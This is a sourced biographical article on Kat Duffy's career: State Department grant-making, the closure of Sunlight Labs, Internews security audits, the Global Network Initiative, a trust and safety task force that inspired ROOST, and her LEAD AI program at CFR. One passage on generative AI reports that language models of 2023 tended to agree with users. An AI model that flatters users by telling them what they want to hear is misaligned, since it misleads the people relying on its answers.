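# Kat Duffy: a career from digital rights and trust and safety to the Council on Foreign Relations

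## Who is Kat Duffy, and what did she do for open government and internet freedom?

Kat Duffy directs LEAD AI, a program on AI deployment at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US membership organisation and foreign policy think tank. She is also a senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy there. She held both titles in October 2026, when she took questions from schools in CFR's *Your Students Asked About AI. A CFR Expert Answered*. Her fellowship is in CFR's Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program, which Adam Segal runs, according to his title in CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026).

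Earlier in her career, Duffy worked in several related fields. Digital rights are human rights, such as free expression and privacy, as they apply online. Internet freedom is policy and aid work against online censorship, surveillance and shutdowns. Trust and safety means preventing and handling abuse and harm on online services. Civil society consists of nonprofits, activists, independent media and other groups outside government and business. For example, a nonprofit lawyer who fights an internet shutdown in court is part of civil society and is defending digital rights. If a foreign government pays her costs, it is funding internet freedom work, and if a social network's staff take down threats against her, they are doing trust and safety work.

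### Law school, Colombia and the State Department

Duffy has a BA from Yale and a law degree from the University of Michigan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' biography *Kat Duffy*. She began her international career in Colombia as a junior professional officer with UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. The biography gives no dates for any of this. The Council's announcement *CFR Welcomes Kat Duffy as a Senior Fellow* repeats these facts in almost the same words, so it adds little independent confirmation.

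At the State Department, Duffy was Senior Programmatic Strategist in the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor (DRL), according to Atlas Corps, an exchange organisation on whose board she has served. Her work there extended well beyond internet freedom. She oversaw foreign aid programs for transparency, independent media, electoral reform, accountable government and the free flow of information. No source gives the year she started at the department, but she left before joining the Sunlight Foundation, where she was running the technology division by about November 2015.

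DRL runs its programs abroad through grants, choosing which projects to fund from proposals by outside organisations. The U.S. Department of State's *Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights and Labor Request for Statements of Interest* (2017) describes the procedure for internet freedom grants a year or two after Duffy left. Applicants first sent a three-page concept note listing the target countries, the sum requested, the objectives and the expected results. A panel, mostly from the bureau's own policy and program offices, judged the notes against fixed criteria rather than against each other, and the bureau invited applicants whose notes were approved to write a full proposal. Applicants could request between $500,000 and $3 million for projects lasting one to three years, and successful applicants waited about nine months for the money.

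The notice divided the field into technology that defeats censorship or secures communications, digital safety for people at risk, policy advocacy, and applied research. It encouraged applicants to bring in local partners and gave strong preference to open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. It discouraged bulk hardware purchases, projects in a single country, and tools that would "dictate or suggest specific content".

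*Evaluation of the Internet Freedom Portfolio Activities* (2022), an outside review that DRL commissioned from DevTech Systems, found that the sampled grants had made progress in all four areas. It found no major criminal use of the tools the bureau had funded, but warned that the number of tools confused users and made it hard for developers to sustain them. The evaluators worked for the bureau under contract and drew partly on interviews with people in the field, so some favorable bias is to be expected. They also looked at programs completed in the previous five years, after Duffy's time, so the review is evidence about the method rather than about her. The funding has since shrunk. The Guardian (2026) quoted a former US official who called the program "effectively gutted" and said that it had issued no grants that year. A State Department spokesperson told the Guardian that the department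 was "reviewing and realigning" its foreign assistance.

CFR and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), in its profile *Kat Duffy*, both credit her with overseeing the implementation of more than $100 million in foreign assistance and philanthropy. The figure covers her work at the State Department and at nonprofits, and neither biography breaks it down by employer, year or grant. At the grant sizes in the 2017 notice, it would come to between 34 and 200 grants, which is plausible for someone who spent years on both sides of the application process. The biographies are the only sources for the figure, and overseeing grants doesn't necessarily mean she chose who received them.

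### Closing Sunlight Labs

The best-documented episode of Duffy's early career is a shutdown at the Sunlight Foundation, a US nonprofit, then about ten years old, that campaigned for open government. Its technical division, Sunlight Labs, turned hard-to-use official data into tools for reporters, programmers and voters. As Labs director, Duffy also had a public policy role. ITIF's *Kat Duffy*, a profile page at a technology policy think tank, lists her for an April 2016 panel on the OPEN Government Data Act.

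The board decided to close Labs. On 20 September 2016 the foundation's chairman, Michael Klein, wrote that the board had found no candidate for executive director with a convincing new strategy, and that it would look for allies or a merger, according to an extract in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2016). Klein gave other reasons too. He thought that advances in technology had reduced the need for the organisation, and that the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling had made it harder to limit the role of money in politics, according to the First Amendment Coalition's *Sunlight Foundation dims its light damaging transparency campaign*.

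Duffy's job was to wind the division down. The next day, in the Sunlight Foundation's *What's next for Sunlight Labs* (2016), she announced that she would leave seven weeks later, on 11 November, and asked outside organisations to adopt the tools. In the Sunlight Foundation's *GitHub and Internet Archive* (2016), she counted what needed a new home: 414 code repositories, 88 domain names, 54 servers and 33 applications on the hosting service Heroku.

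Bill Hunt, the senior technologist, did much of the technical work. About half the projects were on Sunlight's private server, and many had no licence, so nobody outside could legally reuse the code. The Sunlight Foundation's *How we're wrapping up Sunlight Labs in the open* (2016) describes how he moved everything to the code-hosting site GitHub, added licences, and searched for passwords that programmers had left in the files. The system keeps every earlier version of the files, so he had to remove the passwords from each project's whole history. Many projects had clever names that gave no clue to their purpose, and former Labs staff helped write the missing documentation. GitHub agreed to host the collection independently of Sunlight, and the Internet Archive, a digital library, agreed to preserve the websites and datasets.

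Duffy handled the offers from would-be adopters, but the board kept final authority over the decisions. She published the results in the Sunlight Foundation's *Sunlight Labs update* about five weeks after her first announcement.

| Adopter | What it agreed to take on |
|---|---|
| ProPublica, an investigative newsroom | Congress API (a data feed on Congress for programmers), Capitol Words (a search of lawmakers' speeches), Politwoops (politicians' deleted tweets), House Staff Directory, House Expenditure Database |
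| Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in politics | Campaign finance tools |
| The Marshall Project, a newsroom on criminal justice | Hall of Justice, an inventory of almost 10,000 datasets and studies |
| US Department of Commerce | A software package for using Census data |
| Former Labs staff led by James Turk | Open States, which gathers legislative information from all 50 states |
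| Cornell's Legal Information Institute | A planned successor to Docket Wrench, which traced influence in comments on federal regulations |

Every adopter had to keep the projects open source and credit Sunlight as their creator. Sunlight charged nothing for the tools and gave adopters no financial help, although Amazon Web Services offered cloud credits towards the initial costs. Each adopter received the domain names, social media accounts, code and intellectual property. Duffy described all the partners as nonprofits, although her list included the Commerce Department.

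Transfers had to be complete by 10 November, when Duffy and Hunt were leaving. Real-Time Influence Explorer and Political Ad Sleuth were to close just after the 8 November election. Scout, a notification service, was also to close. No one had yet agreed to take over Email Congress, which let constituents write to their representatives by ordinary email. Duffy warned that a completed transfer did not mean a tool would run without interruption.

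She was right about that. When ProPublica (2016) announced on 1 November that it was adopting the five projects, the editor of its data team wrote in a companion post that users would see little change at first. A month after taking over, ProPublica reported that three of the five were online. The Congress API still worked at its old address, but new users could not sign up for access keys, so ProPublica had stopped requiring them. Politwoops had moved to a new address, and the expenditure data was now in Represent, ProPublica's congressional news application. The staff directory was due in mid-December. Capitol Words was down, and ProPublica hoped to restore it before the new Congress met on 3 January.

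ProPublica had planned to move Sunlight's API users to its own Congress API, but after some weeks with the code it decided instead to merge its service into Sunlight's, which it found sturdier and more widely used. ProPublica also wrote that Duffy and Hunt had "worked tirelessly" to place the projects before the servers shut down on 11 November. ProPublica was a friend and beneficiary of Labs, but it was frank about what had broken, and its account agrees with Duffy's on the essentials. According to an archive notice on the Sunlight Foundation's *Hello, Labs*, the foundation was no longer active as of September 2020.

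### Security and digital rights at Internews

Duffy soon moved to Internews, an international nonprofit that supports independent media and digital rights groups. Internews had named her vice president for global technology programs by 13 December 2016, and she introduced herself to colleagues in the field on 11 January 2017 in the mailing-list thread *Tech Event at Internews on Thursday Night* (Duffy, 2017). She still held the post in July 2020. Atlas Corps describes the job as leading strategy, technical approach and institutional learning on technology across Internews' work in more than 50 countries. It was a management role, and Internews' accounts of the projects below credit its Global Technology team without naming her.

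The team's best-known product, SAFETAG (Security Auditing Framework and Evaluation Template for Advocacy Groups), predated Duffy's time there. It is a method for checking how well a small nonprofit protects itself against digital and physical attack. Front Line Defenders' *SAFETAG* (2016) listed it in February 2016, ten months before her appointment. As ICTworks explains, SAFETAG addressed a problem with commercial security tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a client's systems. These tests are expensive and often too aggressive for a small organisation, which may also have more urgent things to do than fix what the testers find.

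Internews has described using its fullest version of the method in a community that had little money or technical skill and faced sophisticated attackers. It first hired trusted local people, who visited offices and explained the project in the local language. A local technical expert then inspected each organisation in person while colleagues tested its website remotely. Each group received a report and a plan that ranked remedies, such as buying licensed software or moving a website to a safer host, as low, medium or high priority.

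The follow-up mattered at least as much as the audit. Internews had learned that even motivated groups with a sound plan could stall after the audit, so it gave them money to carry out the recommendations. It then gave a second round of funding to the groups that had done the most with the first. Experts remained available for emergencies. The groups met monthly and shared warnings over the messaging app Signal, because one organisation's infected email account endangers everyone it writes to. When attackers were using a company's infrastructure, the team gave the company the evidence so it could take down the malicious material.

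Internews reports "dramatic improvements" from this work but gives no figures, and its account is undated, so it cannot be confidently tied to Duffy's years. A later project, Greater Internet Freedom, provides better evidence, although it was reviewing its own audits. Its *Evaluation findings SAFETAG audits increase digital security of organizations* reports that a spring 2023 review found most audited organisations had improved their security. CFR's biography also credits Duffy with some of the first partnerships between high-risk civil society groups in emerging markets and private cybersecurity firms. It names no partners, and SAFETAG may or may not have been part of that work.

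A digital rights project that began in 2017 falls within her tenure. The Global Technology team designed it for places where it believed nobody was yet discussing digital rights, and many of the partners it chose came from other fields. Internews received 181 proposals and worked over three years with people and organisations in 16 countries across four regions. Partners wrote policy papers, ran awareness campaigns and pressed for better laws. Nine of them became the subjects of published case studies, which cover a wide range of problems. In Togo, which had no internet law, the courts were applying the ordinary penal code to online activity. Argentina had adequate intellectual property law, but most artists did not know their rights under it. In Cameroon, AfroLeadership, which had worked on open data for years, turned to digital rights after the government shut the internet down. The case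 studies describe what the partners tried but do not measure what changed.

### The Global Network Initiative

AfroLeadership's next step led to the Global Network Initiative (GNI), where technology companies, civil society, academics and investors work on government demands that affect expression and privacy. A typical demand is an order to hand over a user's data, remove a post or cut off a network. Member companies commit to principles for handling such orders, and GNI assesses whether they apply them in good faith.

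Duffy represented Internews on the board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI). GNI's *Board of Directors (2017–2020)* lists ten seats for companies, five for civil society, two for academics, two for investors, one that alternated between academics and investors, and an independent chair. With ten of the 21 seats, companies were the largest bloc but could not outvote everyone else. The other civil society seats belonged to the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Committee to Protect Journalists, Global Partners Digital and Internet sans Frontières. Each constituency chose its own representatives, so Duffy answered to fellow nonprofits rather than to GNI's staff. The board set strategy and was responsible for the organisation's finances. There is no public record of how she voted or what she proposed there.

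According to her biographies, she served on the board for five years, but the 2017–2020 list accounts for only part of that time. The Global Network Initiative (2020) quoted her as a sitting board member for the nonprofits in a July 2020 press release, three months after a new board was elected to serve until 2023, so she continued into the next term. If she took her seat in 2017, her five years would have ended in about 2022, but neither date is confirmed. The Global Network Initiative's current list, *Board of Directors*, no longer includes her.

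In that press release Duffy spoke of "continuing efforts to diversify GNI's broad membership", and DFRLab's biography credits her with helping to expand and diversify the nonprofit side. GNI did this mainly through a joint fellowship with Internews. In 2019 the two offered twelve places over two years to organisations from Latin America, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The first six were AfroLeadership; CIPESA, a policy group in Uganda; Derechos Digitales in Chile; the Digital Empowerment Foundation and the Software Freedom Law Centre, both in India; and IPANDETEC in Panama. All but AfroLeadership and IPANDETEC already belonged to GNI.

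For the second round, Internews advertised one-year grants of $10,000 to $20,000, plus funding to take part in four GNI board meetings. Fellows would also join policy calls, help write policy papers and deal directly with company representatives. The money came from DRL, the State Department bureau where Duffy had once worked, so she was now on the receiving side of its grants. *Toward a More Global GNI Membership* (Bourassa, 2020) reports that the first fellows travelled to London, Washington and Tunis, presented research at the Oxford Internet Institute and met US and British officials. Six more organisations followed in 2020.

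GNI had by then grown from just over 20 members, mostly in the United States and Western Europe, to more than 60 in 23 countries. Duffy was not solely responsible for that growth. Bourassa recounts that GNI had recruited abroad from the start, and that an earlier fellowship led by Internews had already brought in groups such as Paradigm Initiative. But the fellowships do seem to have done more than pay for travel. The three civil society members on GNI's current board come from CIPESA, Paradigm Initiative and the Software Freedom Law Centre, and all three organisations went through a fellowship that Internews ran or helped to run. Two of them were GNI members before their fellowships began, so they might have reached the board anyway.

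## What was her work on trust and safety?

Duffy founded and became chief executive of RightsDuff Strategies, which the World Economic Forum calls "a boutique advisory firm". According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), she advised companies, governments and nonprofits on socially responsible business practices in the technology sector, on keeping new technologies in line with democratic norms and human rights, and on working with civil society. These descriptions don't include clients, projects or a founding date. Fordham University's *Speakers* listed her in 2024 as both the firm's chief executive and a CFR fellow, so she seems to have kept running the firm after joining CFR.

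Her work on trust and safety consisted of advising, doing research and bringing people together. The best-documented part is a task force she directed at DFRLab in 2023. Her biographies list no job on a platform's own trust and safety team.

### The Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web

DFRLab began assembling the task force in December 2022 in response to several events that autumn, Duffy wrote in her introduction to its final report, the Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023). Within about fifty days, Elon Musk had taken over Twitter, a large cryptocurrency exchange had collapsed, the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on platforms' responsibilities, had come into force, and the public had gained access to generative AI. At the launch in June 2023, Duffy recalled that people in her field had been reeling. According to the Atlantic Council's transcript, she had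 wanted to bring together experts with enough experience to ignore hype, and to look for root causes instead of "playing Whack-A-Mole".

Duffy was one of forty task force members, who came from industry, civil society, academia and philanthropy. The others included Dave Willner, then head of trust and safety at OpenAI; Yoel Roth, who had held a similar job at Twitter; Nighat Dad of the Digital Rights Foundation; and staff of the gaming and chat companies Roblox and Discord. Fifteen organisations, including GNI, also contributed.

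The work took five months, though some recruits had doubted that Duffy could start and finish a task force in six. Duco Experts, a consulting firm, did the initial research, and members then held interviews, roundtables and briefings and reviewed documents. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This probably made company staff more candid, but readers cannot trace a finding to particular people. The final text is not presented as any individual member's opinion.

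Schmidt Futures and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation paid for the project. Eli Sugarman, a fellow at Schmidt Futures, sat on the steering committee, and the heads of companies that sell trust and safety services were members. The task force recommended more philanthropic spending on trust and safety, so it included people who might provide or benefit from that money.

Rose Jackson, who directed DFRLab's Democracy + Tech Initiative, initiated the project, according to the Atlantic Council's president, Fred Kempe. Duffy recruited members, ran the work with her associate director, Nikta Khani, and combined the members' contributions, so the arguments are not hers alone. Camille François, then global director of trust and safety at the game company Niantic, joined Duffy, Jackson and six others on the steering committee. The committee advised on how to run the project and reviewed drafts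 before the other members saw them, according to the Atlantic Council's page on the task force.

Sources differ on her title at the Atlantic Council. DFRLab's profile has "visiting senior fellow", which Kempe also used at the launch. The Atlantic Council's later profile and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) announcement of her appointment both have "nonresident", so she may have moved from one post to the other. Only CFR's biography has "resident", which is probably a mistake.

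### What the task force argued

Members found no universally accepted definition of trust and safety. Their general definition covers harms that arise from using a platform, whereas cybersecurity deals with outsiders' attacks on the platform itself. A thief who breaks into a dating app's servers and steals passwords creates a cybersecurity problem, but one who opens an ordinary account and charms other users out of their savings creates a trust and safety problem, even though every feature worked as designed. The field extends well beyond social media. The Atlantic Council points out in its annex on the state of the field that ride-hailing companies have to deal with assaults and app stores with malicious apps.

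The argument begins with the premise that technology cannot eliminate racism, sexism and struggles for power, which exist offline and so will exist online too. A free society has to accept some harm to keep its freedoms. Companies are still responsible for their choices about design, rules and revenue, because those choices can reduce harm or make it worse. Bad choices hurt people who are already marginalised the most.

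Companies had learned a lot about reducing harm, but for years most of that knowledge stayed inside a few large American firms. It was starting to spread through a professional association formed in 2020 and at least four new conferences that began in 2022. The task force saw an opportunity for civil society, journalists and academics, who had studied the same harms from outside the companies and could now talk to the people who handled them.

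The main obstacle was incentives. Executives tend to see trust and safety as a cost, and they have no standard way to measure how well their team is doing. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher and task force member, said at the launch that when such a team succeeds, nothing bad happens, so it has little to show for its work. Few investors asked about safety.

Companies were also neglecting people who could help them. Most of the more than 100,000 people in the field are content moderators, and many work for contractors in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines. Moderators risk post-traumatic stress, often for low pay, and their warnings may never reach headquarters. Activists who report abuse seldom learn what the company did with the information. Firms that earn most of their money in English-speaking markets have little reason to build good detection systems for other languages.

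Even well-funded teams used methods suited to older online spaces. A large platform can search its whole service for a harassment campaign. But on a federated network such as Mastodon, independent operators run connected servers under their own rules, and few have the staff or software to stop a campaign that moves between servers. In virtual reality, moderators have to judge live speech and movement as well as posts.

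New laws would push companies to act, but members feared that companies would do only the legal minimum. They were particularly worried about a shift from risk assessments to audits. An audit checks what a company has already done, while an assessment considers what a new product might do to its users.

Later events have supported the concern about incentives. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) described heavy layoffs of safety staff from 2023 on, followed by Meta's decision to stop using automated systems that had identified harassment and misinformation.

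The task force made 42 recommendations and listed 20 research questions. It mainly addressed foundations, asking them to fund research on the business value of safety work, give civil society groups flexible funding, and pay for university courses outside the United States and Europe. It wanted companies to blur disturbing images for moderators, look after their mental health and set strict standards for contractors. It argued that governments should direct regulation at harmful ways of making money, and that any law requiring companies to consult civil society should account for the support those groups need to take part. Members also wanted governments to be more open about their own demands for user data and removals, which had been GNI's concern from the start.

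The task force took several ideas from cybersecurity, where companies share warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. It proposed similar bodies for online harms, perhaps beginning with elections. The Atlantic Council's *Learning from Cybersecurity, Preparing for Generative AI* (2023), one of the report's six annexes, shows why this could take time. In the United States, corporate opposition, antitrust worries and mistrust delayed legislation on sharing cybersecurity information until 2015.

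Not all task force members agreed that trust and safety, a corporate and American idea, was the best way to think about the future of the web, and some preferred to start from human rights or democracy. Others warned that certificates and degrees could shut out people without elite educations, including front-line moderators. In response, the task force recommended training through community colleges and long-term studies of whether professional credentials reduced diversity.

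Techdirt's *Important And Needed New Report* welcomed the report, but Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, was a member. The Homeland Security Digital Library's *Building Trust and Safety Online* brought it to US security readers. These notices show that people read the report, but they don't show whether anyone acted on it.

### The proposal for free safety tools

One of the task force's recommendations, a "T&S Tooling Accelerator", has a visible successor. The accelerator would be an independent nonprofit that builds and maintains open-source safety tools. It would also collect tools that platforms and vendors were willing to donate or license, and distribute them to smaller platforms free or at a steep discount.

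The Atlantic Council's *Building Open Trust and Safety Tools* (2023), the annex behind the proposal, drew on five workshops and on interviews, with about fifty professionals taking part in all. It divides the work into detection, enforcement, measurement and transparency. Suppose that a small dating app wants to keep abusive images off its service:

1. When a user uploads a picture, software computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of known abusive images. Some hashing methods can recognise a picture even after someone has altered it slightly.
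2. If nothing matches, a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples, estimates whether the new picture breaks the rules.
3. A rules engine removes clear violations at once and sends doubtful cases to a person, who reviews them on a console.
4. The system records each decision, so the app can measure its mistakes, explain the decision to the user and handle an appeal.

Each step needs software, and companies have repeatedly built their own from scratch. The annex treats this partly as a market failure. The harm that users suffer only partly affects the app's owners, so the owners may spend less on preventing it than would be best for society.

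Buying tools from a vendor carries a different risk, because another company can buy the vendor and withdraw the tools. Twitter bought the safety company Smyte in 2018 and took its product off the market. According to Platformer, Smyte's customers lost access half an hour after the announcement. Discord, one of those customers, had to build a replacement. The annex's initial scan of market data suggested that other companies had bought as many as a third of trust and safety start-ups over the previous decade.

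Tools for queuing cases and recording decisions are easier to share than hate speech classifiers, because almost every platform needs them. Platforms define hate speech differently, so a single classifier won't suit them all. Shared databases can also raise legal questions about personal data.

One objection to open code is that it shows abusers how to evade detection. Some of the experts replied that secrecy offers poor protection and that outside contributors improve the tools. Maintenance was a harder problem, since abusers keep changing their methods and a volunteer project may lose support, so the annex proposed a permanent institution and not just a collection of code. *To Foster Competition In Social Media, Invest In Open Source*, a Techdirt article by the same writers, repeated the case and urged foundations and companies to fund such a body together.

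Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit, launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Its initial funding was $27 million according to Platformer and $28 million according to François's *Launching ROOST*. Sugarman became vice-chair of the board. François, who led the effort, thanked Duffy, Roth, Dave Willner and John Redgrave for their "belief in this project and crucial guidance".

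ROOST closely resembles the proposed accelerator, and several of the same people were involved. However, the task force wanted its accelerator to supply policies as well as tools, whereas ROOST leaves the rules to each platform. In her announcement, François credited work at Columbia University and a wider group of experts but did not mention the task force, so the report may have been one influence on ROOST rather than the plan for it.

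ROOST has since bought the technology of a company called Cove and made it open source, and has helped Discord do the same with its own tools, according to Columbia SIPA's *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey*. Coop, ROOST's tool for reviewing cases, has reached version 1.0, which ROOST's head of product discussed on AT Protocol's *Off Protocol Episode 9*. Meta, Reddit and Snap were not listed as partners at the launch. Their absence matters less for small platforms that need free tools than for the hope of a common standard across the industry.

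### What it expected from generative AI

The task force finished its work about six months after ChatGPT's release. It expected generative AI to let people produce convincing fraud, spam and propaganda more cheaply and with less skill. Moderators would have more material to review, and fakes would be harder to spot. Members thought the public was less prepared to question video and images than text.

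They also saw problems with using language models as moderators. The models of the time could not reliably distinguish true statements from false ones, tended to agree with users, and could pick up prejudice and personal information from the web pages in their training data. A platform that changed its rules would also have to adjust its model. At the launch, Chowdhury added that safety work now had two layers, one at the company that builds a model and another at each company that adapts it. She was not sure the industry had organised itself that way.

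On the other hand, the task force thought generative AI could help moderators by labelling suspicious content, catching spam quickly and improving classifiers for less widely used languages. It expected that people would still need to set policy and review some decisions.

Its prediction that harmful material would overwhelm existing defences has some later support. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone*, written after the 2025 launch, warns that AI-generated child sexual abuse material and automated scams are "scaling faster than legacy tools can stop them". This is plausible because a newly generated image has no earlier copy in a hash database, so a platform has to rely on classifiers and human reviewers to catch it. But ROOST provides new tools and has an interest in describing the old ones as inadequate, so this is only modest evidence.

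Defensive tools have also improved. In 2023 the task force described live voice moderation as difficult and potentially costly. By the time ROOST launched, Roblox had contributed an open-source model that detects abuse, racism and sexual content in audio clips. Smaller companies could use it instead of building their own.

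## How did she come to the Council on Foreign Relations, and what does she do there?

Duffy joined CFR shortly after the task force finished, probably in August 2023. The month comes from The Org, an online directory of companies' staff, and CFR's announcement is undated. August is consistent with the other evidence. In June 2023 she was still presenting the task force's report at the Atlantic Council. Later, at CFR's 28th annual conference for term members (younger professionals with fixed-term memberships), a colleague said she had "recently joined" the think tank, according to the transcript of CFR's *Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*. There is no public account of how CFR recruited her.

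CFR was founded in 1921 and publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. It takes no institutional positions on policy, as CFR vice president Irina Faskianos told state and local officials in *Global Rules and Risks Shaping AI Policy* (CFR, 2026). Duffy's opinions are therefore her own, even when they appear on CFR's website.

Senior fellows are the think tank's researchers. CFR sought original research from candidates for a similar post, *Fellow or Senior Fellow for Technology*, in a job notice circulated by the computing-history group SIGCIS. The title depended on the candidate's experience. Fellows also write for the press, brief officials and chair meetings. In its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), CFR counted more than 800 articles, op-eds and reports by its scholars in twelve months. In May 2025, Duffy chaired CFR's *National Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where she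 introduced the speakers and led the discussion. The panel included Adam Segal and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

### The Cyber Operations Tracker

When Duffy arrived, CFR announced that she would research and write on digital and cyberspace issues, contribute to its Net Politics blog, and oversee updates to a database of state-sponsored hacking. That database, the *Cyber Operations Tracker*, covers publicly known incidents since 2005. At its launch it listed nearly 200 incidents and 16 countries as suspected sponsors, according to *CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks*. It later listed 34 countries, with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea behind 77 percent of the suspected operations.

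The tracker includes an incident only if there is reason to suspect a government's involvement. It covers espionage, sabotage of physical processes, destruction of data, defacement of websites, doxing (publishing someone's private information to harm them) and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic until it stops working. If a foreign intelligence service copies a ministry's email, for example, the theft counts as espionage. CFR leaves out the same theft by activists with no government behind them, partly because reporting on such groups is less reliable.

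CFR's staff built the tracker from existing lists, such as one kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and added incidents from news reports and cybersecurity companies. Different companies often give the same hacking group different names, so the staff also try to match the aliases. They planned to update the database quarterly and list the changes on Net Politics, including any change in the suspected sponsor.

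Those suspicions can be wrong, because attackers plant false clues and borrow each other's code. After the 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde, investigators first blamed a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate. Months later, news emerged that French intelligence suspected Russia. CFR also warns that the tracker over-represents English-speaking countries, because its staff rely on public reports and have limited language skills. The totals are best read as a count of incidents that have become public, and a rise may partly reflect better reporting.

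### Did she take over any of Adam Segal's work?

Segal directs the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program, which runs the tracker. He specialises in security, technology and China, and his books include *The Hacked World Order* (2016). According to CFR's *Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program*, the program studies cyber threats to critical infrastructure, the fragmentation of the global internet, the governance of AI and other new technologies, and relations between governments and technology companies. Duffy is one of three fellows listed under him, along with Jim Baker and Tony Oweke.

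Segal was away when she arrived. He was a senior adviser in the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy from April 2023 to June 2024, according to his CFR biography, *Adam Segal*. MeriTalk, a government-technology publication, reported that the bureau had hired him to lead the development of a US international strategy on cyberspace and digital policy.

Their duties visibly overlap only on the tracker. Segal and a research associate, Connor Fairman, wrote the post on the tracker's changes for early 2020, *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker*. Kyle Fendorf, also a research associate, was the sole author of the post in that series for the last quarter of 2023, when Segal was at the State Department. Segal and Fendorf wrote the post for April to June 2024.

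So CFR gave Duffy oversight of a product that Segal worked on both before and after his absence. But it did not present her as his stand-in. Her name is not on any of these three posts, though she may have supervised them without signing them. There is no evidence that she served as acting director, and it is unclear who ran the program while he was away.

### Working with a technologist in residence

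In 2024 the MacArthur Foundation gave CFR $600,000 over two years to set up a technology initiative, with AI as a key topic, according to the foundation's *Council on Foreign Relations*. One aim was to help policymakers more quickly understand new technologies and research.

CFR also brought in Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist and professor at the University of Virginia who works on the safety of autonomous systems, as its first technologist in residence. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation paid for the post. Duffy introduced him to members at CFR's *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* event on 12 November 2024, where she described his job as bridging AI research and policy research.

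She opened by asking the audience who worked on AI, who felt stuck at cocktail parties when it came up, and who never wanted to hear of it again. Then she asked who had checked the weather that day, and told them they had all been using AI. She argued that people needed to separate what was new about AI from what they had relied on for years.

Elbaum then explained machine learning without equations. A program receives many examples labelled with the right answers, such as images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 pixels by 28, so the computer treats it as a list of 784 brightness values. The program predicts the digit, compares its prediction with the right answer and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. After many rounds, it can usually recognise a handwritten five that wasn't among its examples.

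An audience member asked how the program could tell a five from an S. Elbaum answered that a program trained only on digits can't recognize letters, so it can only assign a probability to each digit. A program trained on both might put the chance of a five at 51 percent and of an S at 49, and it would sometimes choose wrongly. A language model does something similar with words. Given "I like my coffee with", it might assign 45 percent to "sugar" and 40 percent to "cream". It builds a text by predicting one word after another.

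This also helped explain why chatbots make mistakes. Elbaum had asked Microsoft's Copilot how many people worked at CFR and got 457, which he thought too high. When he asked again from his phone, with typing errors, he got between 1,000 and 5,000. The chatbots of 2024 are long out of date, but the example gave an audience of foreign policy specialists a practical reason to check a model's answers.

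Elbaum stayed for ten months. In the University of Virginia's *My sabbatical at CFR*, he recalls studying autonomous weapons with Jonathan Panter and writing with Segal about how the United States should prepare to share leadership in AI. He also organised roundtables with defence officials and industry leaders, and briefed members of Congress. He thanks Duffy among his "colleagues and co-authors" but describes no joint research with her, so her best-documented part in his residency is that evening's event. He is now an adjunct senior fellow at CFR, according to its page *Sebastian Elbaum*. In November 2026 he was the speaker at Faskianos's webinar, for which more than 470 people from 47 states and territories had registered.

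### LEAD AI

CFR launched LEAD AI, with Duffy as director, in its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June 2026. The program brings together company executives, technical experts, officials and civil society leaders to find ways of using AI that strengthen democracy. According to CFR's *LEAD AI*, the program's premise is that "deployment decisions are governance decisions".

For example, suppose a city buys software to screen applications for housing aid. Someone has to decide what data the software uses, whether a person reviews its refusals, and whether applicants can appeal. These choices determine how the city treats its residents, even if they may look like details of a purchase, and the city may make them long before any legislature passes a law on AI. CFR applies the argument to other countries with the slogan "AI deployment is foreign policy", since countries that adopt American or Chinese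 systems may also adopt some of the choices built into them.

LEAD AI has four lines of inquiry:

- what trustworthy use of AI looks like in practice, and whether it could set American AI apart from other countries' products
- what AI's development and widespread adoption mean for national security
- what new forms of governance AI needs, given its geopolitical importance and the speed of its growth
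- how policy experts and technologists can learn from each other

The first of these rests on a commercial assumption as well as a democratic one. Foreign buyers might prefer a system they can inspect and challenge, or they might choose the cheapest one that works. CFR poses this as a question for the program to study, and answering it well would require evidence of what buyers choose.

The program is small and draws heavily on the rest of the think tank. Besides Duffy, CFR lists program coordinator Arielle Geismar, research associate Jacob Wentz and program assistant Lauren Masquida. Of the 24 publications, meetings and media appearances in the program's archive, nine carry Duffy's name. Others are by colleagues such as Chris McGuire, Vinh Nguyen and Jessica Brandt, and one is by CFR's president, Michael Froman. Wentz also worked with Brandt and Segal on CFR's July 2026 survey of experts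 about AI and the balance of power. The archive therefore shows CFR's work on AI better than it shows what Duffy's team has produced by itself.

### Who pays for it

CFR names three supporters of LEAD AI: the MacArthur Foundation, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors and the Hewlett Foundation, which had also helped pay for Duffy's task force. CFR doesn't say how much each has given, but the funders' own records provide some of that information.

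Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reported in May a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a joint fund set up by ten foundations. It is the largest grant on record that names LEAD AI, and it pays for policy ideas and analysis and for informed public discussion of AI. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages the fund, which probably explains why it is on CFR's list. MacArthur is one of the ten foundations, so it also supports LEAD AI through the fund. Its $600,000 grant in 2024 went to CFR's wider technology initiative and does not mention LEAD AI.

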